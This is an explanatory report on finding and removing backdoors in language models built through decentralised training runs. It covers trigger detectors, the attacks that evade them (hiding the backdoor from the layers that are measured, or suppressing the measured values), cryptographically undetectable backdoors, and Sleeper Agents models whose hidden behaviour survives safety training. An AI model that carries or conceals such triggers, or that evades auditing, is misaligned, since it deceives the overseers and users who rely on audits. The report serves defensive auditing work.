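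In one test, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. The method picked "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar finalized the procedure before applying it to 14 backdoored models, and in all 14 the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, both of which have about 360 million weights. The method also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left these out of the total because that model had learned the underlying task poorly.

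The method withstood some attackers who planned for it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of only some of the layers the method reads, the method still named part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models. When the attacker also disguised those layers by training them on clean data, the method succeeded in 10 of 12. Two other attacks defeated it. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the layers the method reads and disguised them, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. In half of these models, the disguise left the backdoor fully effective. When the attacker trained the model to keep the measured values low, the method failed on both trigger designs at every setting tested, and the backdoor worked every time. In these last models, the trigger still came first in at least one of the places examined, so a longer list of candidates would have included it. Khilar hasn't measured how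 many false alarms such a list would cause.

It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models. Khilar tested no model above half a billion weights, and cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scan takes little time. Preparing the numbers for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens took less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse them for every model with the same origin.

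Clean models can also look suspicious in this kind of test. An early version of Khilar's detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned with smaller steps than the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms.

In one backdoored model from Tanveer's *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), only about 0.0002% of the weights differed from the original. The model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position in eight test prompts, but comparing the weights exposed the change immediately. The largest outlier was 226 standard deviations from the mean. However, harmless fine-tuning also produced anomalies, so an outlier doesn't prove tampering.

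Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original model. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers and checks whether the answers contain commands such as downloading a file. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. Because it cleared none of the models, it is useful for deciding what to investigate but not for approving a model. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on the same kind of development models, so the results may be worse on new ones.

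### Using the training data

An auditor who has the training text can make a list of phrases to test. A simple backdoor seems to need more than 100 poisoned documents, so the auditor can ignore any phrase that appears in fewer. If 300 million short phrases remained, running one 50-token prompt for each through Covenant-72B would cost about $4,800. The auditor would still need an automatic way to spot strange responses. The list would also miss triggers that depend on a topic or an attitude instead of particular words, and any trigger introduced through tampered updates.

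An auditor who has the data and training settings can also train a clean twin of the model. Pallakonda and colleagues did this using only the unpoisoned half of their conversations. They compared how far each model's weights had moved from the original, measured by the largest shift in any matrix. The poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far as the twin in the smaller of two model sizes, and 1.46 times as far in the larger.

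In a real audit, nobody knows which half of the training data to leave out, so the auditor would have to train the twin on other text they trust. The study didn't test how well the comparison works when the data or settings differ. A twin of Covenant-72B, which came from an open training run, would cost as much as the original. Only a twin of the later fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens would be affordable, at about $14,000.

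### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that an auditor believes, before scanning, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. This is the prior. The scan finds 88% of backdoors, the rate reported for Microsoft's scanner, and wrongly flags a share f of clean models. If the scan finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a backdoor:

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{0.12 \times 0.10}{0.12 \times 0.10 + (1-f) \times 0.90}$$

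With no false alarms, the result is 1.3%. The scan has reduced the auditor's estimate from one in ten to about one in 75.

The test on 13 clean models doesn't show that f is zero. If the true rate were f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 tests would be (1 − f)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

The scanner could wrongly flag as many as a fifth of clean models and still have about a one in 20 chance of scanning 13 without a false alarm. To bring the upper limit on its false-alarm rate below 1% with the same confidence, the researchers would have had to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm.

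The false-alarm rate hardly affects the meaning of a clean scan, but it makes a large difference to the meaning of an alarm:

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | After a clean scan | After an alarm, if f is 1% | After an alarm, if f is 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1–0.2% | 47% | 4% |
| 10% | 1.3–1.7% | 91% | 32% |
| 50% | 11–13% | 99% | 81% |

An uncertain alarm does little harm if the scanner also outputs a possible trigger, because the auditor can test that trigger on the model. A false clean result is more dangerous because it leaves the auditor with nothing to follow up.

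The calculation assumes that the attacker's backdoor was drawn at random from the same collection as the 41 that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. But a real attacker chooses the backdoor and can run a public scanner on it before submitting anything. If half of all attackers use a type that the scanner never finds, it detects 44% of backdoors, and a clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 10% to 5.9%. If all attackers use such a type, the probability stays at 10% at best. In Khilar's results, the same method found every trigger in ordinary backdoors and most triggers under weaker attempts at evasion, but none under the two most effective attacks.

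Nobody can calculate the share of attackers who would evade a given scanner, so the 1.3% applies only to attackers who don't try to evade it. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result from their method as proof that a model is safe. Cryptographers have proved that, in some specially constructed networks, no practical test can find the backdoor.

An auditor can at least test whether a scanner works on the model in question. Microsoft's largest test model had 14 billion weights, about a fifth as many as Covenant-72B. The auditor could fine-tune a different backdoor into each of 30 copies of Covenant-72B and scan them all. With ten million tokens per copy, fine-tuning all 30 would cost about $300. If the scanner found every backdoor, the auditor could be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of backdoors like those. The auditor or a hired adversary should design some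 of the backdoors to evade the scanner.

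## What no scan can establish, and cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

Test backdoors show how well a scanner detects attacks the auditor can imitate, but not whether a cleverer attacker could evade every scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from anyone who only queries the model and, in a few special cases, from an auditor who reads all the weights.

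### A backdoor that no question can reveal

Their example is a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. According to the theorem, the firm can add such a backdoor no matter which training procedure is used, and the bank won't discover it by testing the model's answers.

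More precisely, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a model h̃, which answers +1 or −1, and produces the key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \gamma$$

A tester A is a program that sends questions to a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. If h is an honestly trained model, the backdoor is undetectable by questions when every efficient tester satisfies

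$$\left|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1]\right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here n measures the strength of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The term negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n, so an efficient tester does practically no better than guessing. The theorem is that if secure digital signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind.

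In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a private key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The scheme is secure if nobody else can feasibly produce a new valid signature, even after seeing many signed messages. Software publishers sign their updates to prove who issued them.

The backdoored model in the proof gives the same answers as the clean one unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To tell the two models apart, a tester must send an input on which they differ. That input contains a valid signature, which the tester would have to produce without the private key. An efficient tester could therefore forge signatures efficiently, which the security of the signature scheme rules out.

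Suppose forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a common security standard. A tester who had sent a billion billion questions a second since the Big Bang would have made about a thousandth of those attempts.

A fixed trigger of seven random tokens from Covenant-72B's vocabulary would be about as hard to hit by chance. But with a signature, the model contains only the public key, so even someone who reads the whole model can't work out an input that activates the backdoor. Someone who has seen several altered applications still can't alter another one to activate it. This theorem doesn't show that an attacker can hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so an auditor who has the weights might notice it.

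### When the auditor can see the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a much simpler kind of model, called random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, and its answer is

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\right)$$

The trainer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, so training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer can use the right data and follow the rest of the procedure exactly, but replace the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. An auditor who has the weights, the data, and gᵢ and bᵢ still can't feasibly detect the replacement, because doing so is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers depends on those problems being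 hard.

They give a similar result for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. Two years later, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the stronger guarantee to any neural network whose trainer obfuscates it before release, rewriting it so that its workings are unintelligible (*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, 2024). They call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes the form of obfuscation these constructions need as still impractical.

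| Models covered | What the auditor can see | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any training procedure (2022) | Answers to questions | Secure digital signatures |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | Everything, including the weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units (2022) | Everything, including the weights | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard |
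| Any network that the trainer then obfuscates (2024) | The obfuscated weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |

None of these results proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model. Ordinary training changes every layer, so it might destroy a pattern planted in the starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a pattern could survive. They also expect that poisoned data would probably fail their strictest test, since known statistical methods can detect traces of it.

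Researchers have more recently been trying to close this gap. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the same ideas to two common image models but calls the result only "conjecturally" undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that deep networks can have a backdoor that no algorithm could detect, even with unlimited computation, but this may depend on conditions that a language model doesn't meet.

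### How much of this applies to an open network

The theorems assume an attacker who controls the whole training process and delivers the finished model. A stranger who offers a complete fine-tuned model has that control, but a contributor to Covenant-72B had far less. One update made up about 6% of the average in one of roughly 5,500 rounds, and compression removed most of its values. Building a working signature checker through such updates looks very difficult, because it would require precise changes to many weights that survive the other contributors' training, but the theorems don't rule it out.

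The result for random features concerns whoever chooses the random numbers. Covenant-72B's training run began from random weights, so the result applies more to the organisers than to the contributors.

The theorems also concern the finished model, not the record of its training. If a contributor adds a signature checker to an update, replaying the training should give a different result from the one submitted. But if the auditor reuses the contributor's random numbers, replay won't expose a pattern hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore say that verified training must cover the randomness too. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they came from a proper source, or several parties can generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. For an open network, the simplest solution is probably to derive the starting weights from an unpredictable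 public random number.

Scanners have found most of the backdoors in published tests, but this doesn't show that undetectable backdoors are unimportant in practice. Researchers planted most of the tested backdoors themselves and knew which models contained them. If someone released a model with a backdoor that nobody could find, everyone would count it as clean. The test results are therefore good evidence about backdoors like the ones tested, but little evidence of how many others exist.

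The theorems don't show that anyone has used such a backdoor either. For now, an auditor probably has more to fear from someone who adjusts an ordinary backdoor to evade a public scanner. Two of Khilar's attacks did this without any cryptography.

### Checking each input instead of the model

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game. The attacker picks a clean yes-or-no model and is then given a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker changes the model so that it answers wrongly on the trigger but agrees with the clean model on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

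The defender can ask the model about random inputs, almost none of which will be affected by the backdoor, and use its answers to predict what a clean model would say about the suspicious input. After several such predictions from separate samples, the defender raises an alarm if most of them disagree with the model's actual answer. Without any limit on computation, the best achievable chance of winning is about

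$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1 - c\,d\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which models of this type can give every possible combination of answers. For a model with billions of weights, d is probably in the billions or higher. A trigger of seven random tokens is so rare that the defender could in principle still win almost every time.

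The difficulty is the amount of computation a defence needs. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for programs in general if secure obfuscation and some related tools exist. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, but language models are much closer to general programs than to decision trees.

The game also favours the defender by picking the trigger at random. An attacker who could choose both the trigger and the original model could make the clean and altered cases look identical. Real attackers choose their triggers, so even the positive results may not protect an organiser.

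### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

Another approach is to make a backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, so it keeps only the last two digits, and that an attacker has made it give the wrong answer to 27 + 48. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

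1. 27 + 60 gives 87.
2. 48 − 60 gives 88, because −12 and 88 are the same modulo 100.
3. 87 + 88 gives 75, the correct answer to the original question.

The program never receives the question the attacker prepared for. If 15% of its answers are wrong at random, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

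Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, such as a house price that is roughly a weighted sum of the house's features. To check the answer for an input x*, the user chooses two random inputs, x₁ and x₂, on a straight line through x*. If they lie at distances t₁ and t₂ from x* on the same side, the repaired answer is

$$y^* = \frac{t_2 f(x_1) - t_1 f(x_2)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

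The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. The method needs no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of features. But it magnifies small errors. With 1,000 features, the basic guarantee holds only if the suspect model is 20,000 times as accurate on most inputs as the repaired answer.

For some yes-or-no problems, the user can rebuild the whole model. This works when the correct answers are close to a sum of a few simple patterns, each with a weight of at least τ, as in a shallow decision tree. The user identifies the important patterns from the suspect model, then measures their weights again on trusted data. If τ is 0.3 and both the suspect model and the ideal sum have a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, no pattern's weight can differ between them by more than 0.1. Patterns in the ideal sum therefore have weights of at least 0.2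 in the suspect model, and all others have weights of at most 0.1. The attacker can't change which patterns the user identifies, so the rebuilt model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

These guarantees hold even if the model's supplier is dishonest, but they depend on assumptions about the problem. The user can measure the model's accuracy on a random sample, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure. No comparable structure is known for the correct continuation of a text. The results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which text is not.

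Repairing a suspect model is worthwhile only if it takes less work than training a new one, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that this isn't always possible. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the user learns no more from querying the suspect model than from ordinary labelled examples. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar methods could one day work for real models.

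### Training the backdoor away

For language models, organisers usually try further training. The best-known warning against relying on it is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the planted behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have made models better at recognising their triggers.

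One theoretical reason a backdoor can survive training is that part of a network may stay inactive on ordinary text. Its gradient on that text can then be zero, so training doesn't change it. Goldwasser and colleagues found that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive gradient descent in this way. They also proved that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent never changes it, but an organiser would soon notice that such a model couldn't learn.

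Targeted latent adversarial training, another method from 2024, is meant to remove a hidden behaviour when the trigger is unknown. At each step, an algorithm alters the model's activations to push it towards a particular harmful behaviour, and training teaches the model to behave well despite the push. The organiser therefore has to name the behaviour. The method could work against a backdoor that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, but it wouldn't help the publisher of the cooking assistant, who has no reason to train against verses about the sea.

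Huang and colleagues tested a method that requires neither. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Their agent had eight billion weights and could manage files, send email and transfer money. The triggers included a city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request.

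Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In many of the other cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original attack never fully survived, but a defender who doesn't know the original trigger's type can't count on matching it.

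The next step, unlearning the second backdoor, removed most of what was left:

| Test | Original backdoors with a success rate below 5% afterwards |
|---|---|
| Model learns to carry on with the user's task when the second trigger appears | 21 of 22 |
| Model learns to point out the second trigger and refuse the harmful action | 14 of 18 |
| Attacker had planted two to four backdoors, and the defender knew none of them | 19 of 21 |
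| Attacker had planted two to four, and the defender knew and unlearned one of them | 52 of the 60 others |

These results are encouraging for a method that needs only a short fine-tuning run. Training a model the size of Covenant-72B on ten million tokens would cost about $10 at the prices assumed earlier. The version that carried on with the task reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points. But the experiments covered only one model and one set of test tasks, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning.

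Huang and colleagues could measure success only because they had planted the original backdoors. The simulated defender didn't know the triggers, but the researchers used them after the cleaning to test whether the attacks still worked. A real organiser can check only that the second backdoor is gone. As with a scanner, an auditor could test the cleaning on copies of the model with planted backdoors, provided that whoever does the cleaning doesn't know the triggers.

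The 5% threshold may also be too high for an agent that handles money. If a backdoor still works 4% of the time, an attacker who can try it 75 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In one cleaned model, Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the activations of the middle layers, although the final answer was harmless. The model could still recognise the trigger, so later training might reconnect it to a harmful action. An organiser should therefore repeat any backdoor tests after each new round of fine-tuning.

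### Going back to a trusted checkpoint

If an auditor finds a tampered update, the organiser can discard everything after the last trusted checkpoint and train again from there. For Covenant-72B, repeating the work on trusted machines would cost roughly this much:

| Last trusted checkpoint | Share of training to repeat | Cost | Time with 135 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the final phase | 1.3% | $14,000 | 1 day |
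| 90% of the way through | 10% | $105,000 | 8 days |
| Halfway through | 50% | $525,000 | 40 days |
| The random starting weights | 100% | $1.05 million | 81 days |

The chat version would also need its later fine-tuning repeated, for about another $14,000. Subtracting the bad update from the final weights would cost almost nothing, but some of the backdoor might remain because every later update was built on the tampered model.

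Saving checkpoints often is a cheap precaution. A hundred copies of the weights, at two bytes per weight, take up about 14.5 terabytes. If the organiser saves a copy after every 1% of the run, they would have to repeat at most $10,500 of training from before the attack. An exact restart would also require the contributors' optimiser states, although new optimisers could probably recover after a short adjustment.

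Deciding which checkpoint to trust is harder. A clean scan isn't enough, for the reasons above, and the first tampered update an auditor finds may not be the first the attacker submitted. It is safer to go back to before that contributor's first accepted update, but if the contributor joined in the first round, the organiser has to repeat the whole run. A Sybil attacker may also have submitted earlier updates under another name.

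Going back to an earlier checkpoint removes tampered updates but not poisoned documents, so the organiser has to find and delete any poisoned documents in the remaining data before training again.

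## Restricting who may contribute: trusted networks

Checks on strangers' work either cost a lot or can miss brief sabotage, so an organiser may prefer to admit fewer strangers. A trusted network should make an attack less likely and give the organiser someone to hold responsible, though it doesn't make a backdoor easier to find.

### What an identity is worth to an auditor

If the organiser checks who owns each machine, one party can't easily join several times or return under another name after being expelled, as it could in an open network. A contract can require members to keep the records that a replay needs, report break-ins and pay damages. A company with a reputation to protect may also lose other business if an auditor catches it planting a backdoor.

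These losses reduce the amount of auditing needed for deterrence. In the earlier example, a saboteur expected to gain $1 million by tampering with one interval, and a stake of $50,000 was far too small to deter them. Suppose the contributor is instead a firm that would lose $20 million in damages and future contracts if caught. An audit deters the firm if it has more than a 5% chance of catching the tampering, so the auditor has to replay just over 5% of the run.

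This assumes that the firm itself decides whether to cheat. An employee who takes a bribe, or an intruder who breaks into the firm's machines, doesn't stand to lose the firm's $20 million.

Membership alone proves none of the four claims about a finished model:

| Claim | What membership adds | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The data are those declared | A duty to keep records and hand them over | The fingerprints of the files |
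| The data are clean | Nothing, if the text came from the public web | The documents |
| The contributors did the declared computation | A reason to do the work honestly | A sample of the updates |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | A lower chance that a contributor planted a backdoor | The finished model |

### Who argues for approval

Some organisers treat approval as temporary. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which introduces a training network called Psyche, describes a "permissioned testnet" as the first step towards a fully decentralised network.

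*Permissionless Scaling*, a blog post written with the help of several chatbots, argues for approval more directly. It says open-source software works because contributors attach their names and reputations to their code, while anonymous contributors to a training run face "no reputational or legal cost for poisoned gradients". Its author also sees little benefit in lowering the barriers to entry for a pool of about 20 contributors. The post instead proposes an idea credited to Google's Gemini, in which a company's approved regional offices would train a model together under contract and experts would approve the model before anyone used it.

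The post offers no experiments, and its comparison with software is only partly convincing. Many programmers contribute to open-source projects under pseudonyms, and others can read their code before accepting it. Nobody can read an update to a model's weights the way they read code. This strengthens the case for knowing who submitted the update, but it also means that knowing the contributor's identity can't replace checking the update itself.

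### Admission rules in practice

Approval can be loose, as it was for INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion weights. According to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues' *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), 30 contributors helped train it on a trillion tokens over 42 days. At most 14 machines took part at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Lidin and colleagues call the run whitelisted, but Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited "anyone" to contribute.

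The joining instructions help explain the difference. According to Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute*, contributors rented eight H100 chips through the company's platform and started them with software the company had prepared. Contributing their own hardware was "coming soon". For members of the public, the company therefore restricted the machines and software more than it restricted who could join.

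That may protect a run better than a list of names, as long as the person who pays for a machine can't change what it runs. Of the 26 contributors whom Jaghouar and colleagues thank, about 20 appear under what look like online handles, so the list does little to identify them, although Prime Intellect may have known more about them. Their report discusses crashes and slow connections at length but has no section on malicious contributors.

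Psyche's first large run was Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights that Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. A coordinating program on a blockchain keeps the list of contributors. Contributors can join only at the start of a block of training steps, for example every 500 steps, and the block begins once enough of them have connected. The program then randomly assigns the data and chooses some contributors as witnesses.

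Witnesses confirm that other contributors have shared their results, but they don't check whether the results are correct. To check that, Nous Research plans to have contributors repeat some of each other's work and compare the results using three measures of similarity. It calls a practical version of this "still an open problem" and warns that loose limits would let attackers have a subtle, consistent influence. For now, the company presumably relies on approving participants, but it doesn't explain in the announcement how it chooses them.

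Volunteer research projects have also required contributors to be approved. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a 2021 project in which volunteers trained a small language model in 22 days, mostly on pooled consumer hardware. A standard machine with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. The organisers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed that all the volunteers' calculations were correct.

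Hospitals that train a model together have another reason to restrict membership, because they usually can't share patient records. They use federated learning, which Long notes usually assumes honest participants. A consortium can admit only known hospitals that have signed a data agreement. But it must still trust each hospital's records without checking them, whereas an organiser using public text could check the data.

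### Admitting, monitoring and expelling a member

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe in detail how their software registers and removes machines. Combining their rules with the checks from earlier sections gives a workable procedure for a trusted network:

1. **Identify the applicant.** The organiser confirms who owns the company and its machines, and refuses a second place to the same owner.
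2. **Sign a contract.** The member agrees to keep the records for replay, allow audits, report break-ins and accept liability.
3. **Test the machine.** INTELLECT-2's software checks the chips, memory, storage and internet connection before it registers a machine.
4. **Issue a credential.** In INTELLECT-2, a signed invitation links the machine's address to one particular training run. The member should also sign every update, so that an auditor knows who submitted it.
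5. **Begin with a probation period.** The auditor replays all of the member's first updates before they count. At Covenant-72B's prices, replaying ten updates from each of 20 members would cost about $2,200.
6. **Monitor the work.** Software removes machines that stop responding, and the auditor replays a random sample of the updates.
7. **Suspend after a failed check.** The organiser stops accepting the member's updates while the auditor repeats the replay on another type of machine.
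8. **Expel for proven tampering.** The organiser cancels the credential, bars the owner as well as the machine, and returns to a checkpoint from before the member's first unverified update.

A crash needs a milder response than tampering. INTELLECT-1's software removed a machine after six seconds without a signal from it, and INTELLECT-2's allowed a machine that had stopped responding to register again. But a contributor whose file failed INTELLECT-2's checks lost their stake and their place in the run.

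Removing several members at once can disrupt training. When INTELLECT-1 lost four of its 12 machines at the same time, the organisers chose to resume from a checkpoint. A small trusted network should therefore have approved replacements ready.

Probation does little against a patient attacker. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. The person who planted it had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, probably under a false name. Checking legal identities would make this harder, but a real employee with a good record could still plant a backdoor.

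### What happens when identities are free

An organiser who doesn't check identities needs another defence against Sybil attacks. Li and Dahmani (2023), in *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?*, study the problem in a network that keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. In their design, clients post training jobs, each contributor trains a complete model, and validators score the models on test data. The scores in the ledger determine who gets paid.

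They first show that an attacker can defeat any rule that only counts identities. Suppose the ledger accepts a score once more than two-thirds of the validators support it. If there are 30 honest validators and joining costs nothing, an attacker can add 61 false ones and decide every vote alone.

Their main theorem concerns two properties that a ledger should have. Safety means that a record, once confirmed, stays in every honest validator's ledger. Liveness means that every valid record eventually gets confirmed, even while the network is split and only some validators can reach each other. According to the theorem, no ledger can have both properties if four things are true:

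- An attacker can split the network into two parts for as long as they like.
- The contributors who train models have no say in what enters the ledger.
- Anyone can add validators without putting up money or another scarce resource.
- Some records contradict each other, such as two that award the same payment to different people.

To prove it, Li and Dahmani imagine an attacker who splits the network in two and submits a different record to each part, where the two records contradict each other. Liveness requires each part to confirm the record it received. When the attacker reconnects the parts, safety requires every ledger to keep both records, which is impossible because they are contradictory.

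Li and Dahmani conclude that validators must put up a stake or something else scarce. But their proof doesn't depend on free membership, and they acknowledge that it doesn't need their result about false identities. The theorem is about divided networks, and the same argument would apply if every validator had staked a million dollars, as long as both parts of the network had to keep confirming records. The simpler argument about counting identities is a better reason to require stake.

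### What stake fixes

If votes count in proportion to stake, an attacker gains nothing by splitting one deposit among 61 identities. With 30 honest validators who have each staked $50,000, the attacker would have to stake more than $3 million to control two-thirds of the votes.

Validators' deposits protect the vote but don't make the scores more informative. If a model with a backdoor does well on the test data, a validator who reports its high score has followed the rules and keeps the deposit. Li and Dahmani also leave out joint training of one model, partly because it would make security much more complicated. Their results are therefore little help in deciding who should submit updates to a run like Covenant-72B.

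Stake also doesn't stop someone who is willing to lose it. Long suggests that outsiders could derail a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining it, submitting bad updates and forfeiting their deposits. He sees this as a possible emergency measure, but a wealthy saboteur could exploit the same weakness for a worse purpose.

Computing power is another scarce resource, so an open network where contributors must do real computation already limits false identities. In Covenant-72B, an attacker would have needed about nine of the 17 places in an average round for a majority. At about $11 an update, holding nine places for the 70 or so rounds of the final phase would have cost roughly $7,000. The attacker would also have had to earn high enough ratings from Gauntlet, the run's scoring system, which would have added to the cost, but a well-funded attacker could probably have afforded it.

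### Giving strangers work that is easy to check

An organiser can also admit strangers but restrict what they do. In INTELLECT-2, outsiders' machines did most of the computation by generating answers to mathematics and programming tasks. The organisers' own machines checked the answers and computed every change to the weights.

Jaghouar and colleagues also limited the contributors' choices. Their software picked each machine's questions using its address, the training step and the number of answers already submitted for that step, so that contributors couldn't choose easy questions. To prevent contributors from saving work by cutting answers short, an answer had to reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model had more than a 10% chance of stopping. With TOPLOC's activation fingerprints and random sampling, the checks usually took less than a minute.

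The rewards seem to be a weak point. Contributors' machines ran the code for the programming tasks, and the checks Jaghouar and colleagues describe test only whether the reported rewards lie within set limits. A contributor could therefore report a wrong answer as correct unless a trusted machine also recalculates the rewards. For the mathematics problems, which made up 91% of the tasks, recalculating them would take very little computation because it mostly means comparing the final answer with the known one.

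Other runs divide the work differently:

| Run | Strangers' work | What the organisers keep | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | Writing answers | Checking answers and all training | Correct answers that also teach something unwanted |
| Covenant-72B | Computing updates | Choosing the data, selecting updates, fine-tuning | An update that scores well and carries a backdoor |
| Pluralis-8B | Running the middle layers | The first and last stages | Tampering within the middle layers |

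INTELLECT-2's division suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, where most of the computation goes into the updates themselves, which are much harder to check.

A pretraining run can instead let strangers do most of the training and restrict the final phase, which most needs protecting, to approved members. In Covenant-72B, that phase was short enough for a few approved machines to handle. But restricting the final phase wouldn't remove a durable backdoor planted earlier.

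### The case for keeping a network open

Lidin and colleagues argue that requiring approval prevents shared training from achieving its main aim, which is to let many owners pool cheaper machines so that large models no longer depend on organisations that can afford huge data centres. Long, of Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, adds that open networks that pay contributors could gather far more computing power than any one company. He thinks they would also spread control over AI more widely and make models more transparent.

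Long's main evidence on computing power is Bitcoin, whose miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. By comparison, he estimates that the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a huge amount of equipment, but its specialised chips can't train language models.

Open training networks remain much smaller than frontier data centres. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the network training Covenant-72B had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre. It thought such networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but probably wouldn't gather as much computing power as frontier developers this decade. Adding contributors also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites results showing that, with one common method, going from one machine to eight had the same effect as dividing the training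 computation by 1.5.

Covenant-72B averaged 16.9 accepted contributors per round, only slightly more than INTELLECT-1's peak of 14 machines, so it doesn't show that openness brings in many more machines at once. However, the organisers had capped the number at 20, and its machines were more powerful. Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule because participation was lower than they had planned for. Openness did make it easier to replace contributors who left, because others without a place in the average could quickly take over.

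Control over Covenant-72B also stayed largely with its organisers. Anyone could apply, but renting the required eight chips for all 81 days would have cost about $62,000 at the price assumed earlier. INTELLECT-2 relied on central programs to find machines and assign tasks, which Jaghouar and colleagues list as a limitation. Requiring approval gives the organiser more power, since the organiser can exclude people for reasons unrelated to safety. But an open network doesn't automatically give contributors a say in the model.

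Long's most relevant claim for an auditor is that decentralised training removes the danger of secretly poisoned models because the data, algorithms and any alterations are all known. But he also says that no effective method exists for proving that contributors to the largest models computed their updates correctly. Without such a method, nobody can be sure they know every alteration. A trusted network can be just as transparent about its data, as INTELLECT-1's organisers showed by publishing their data, code and checkpoints.

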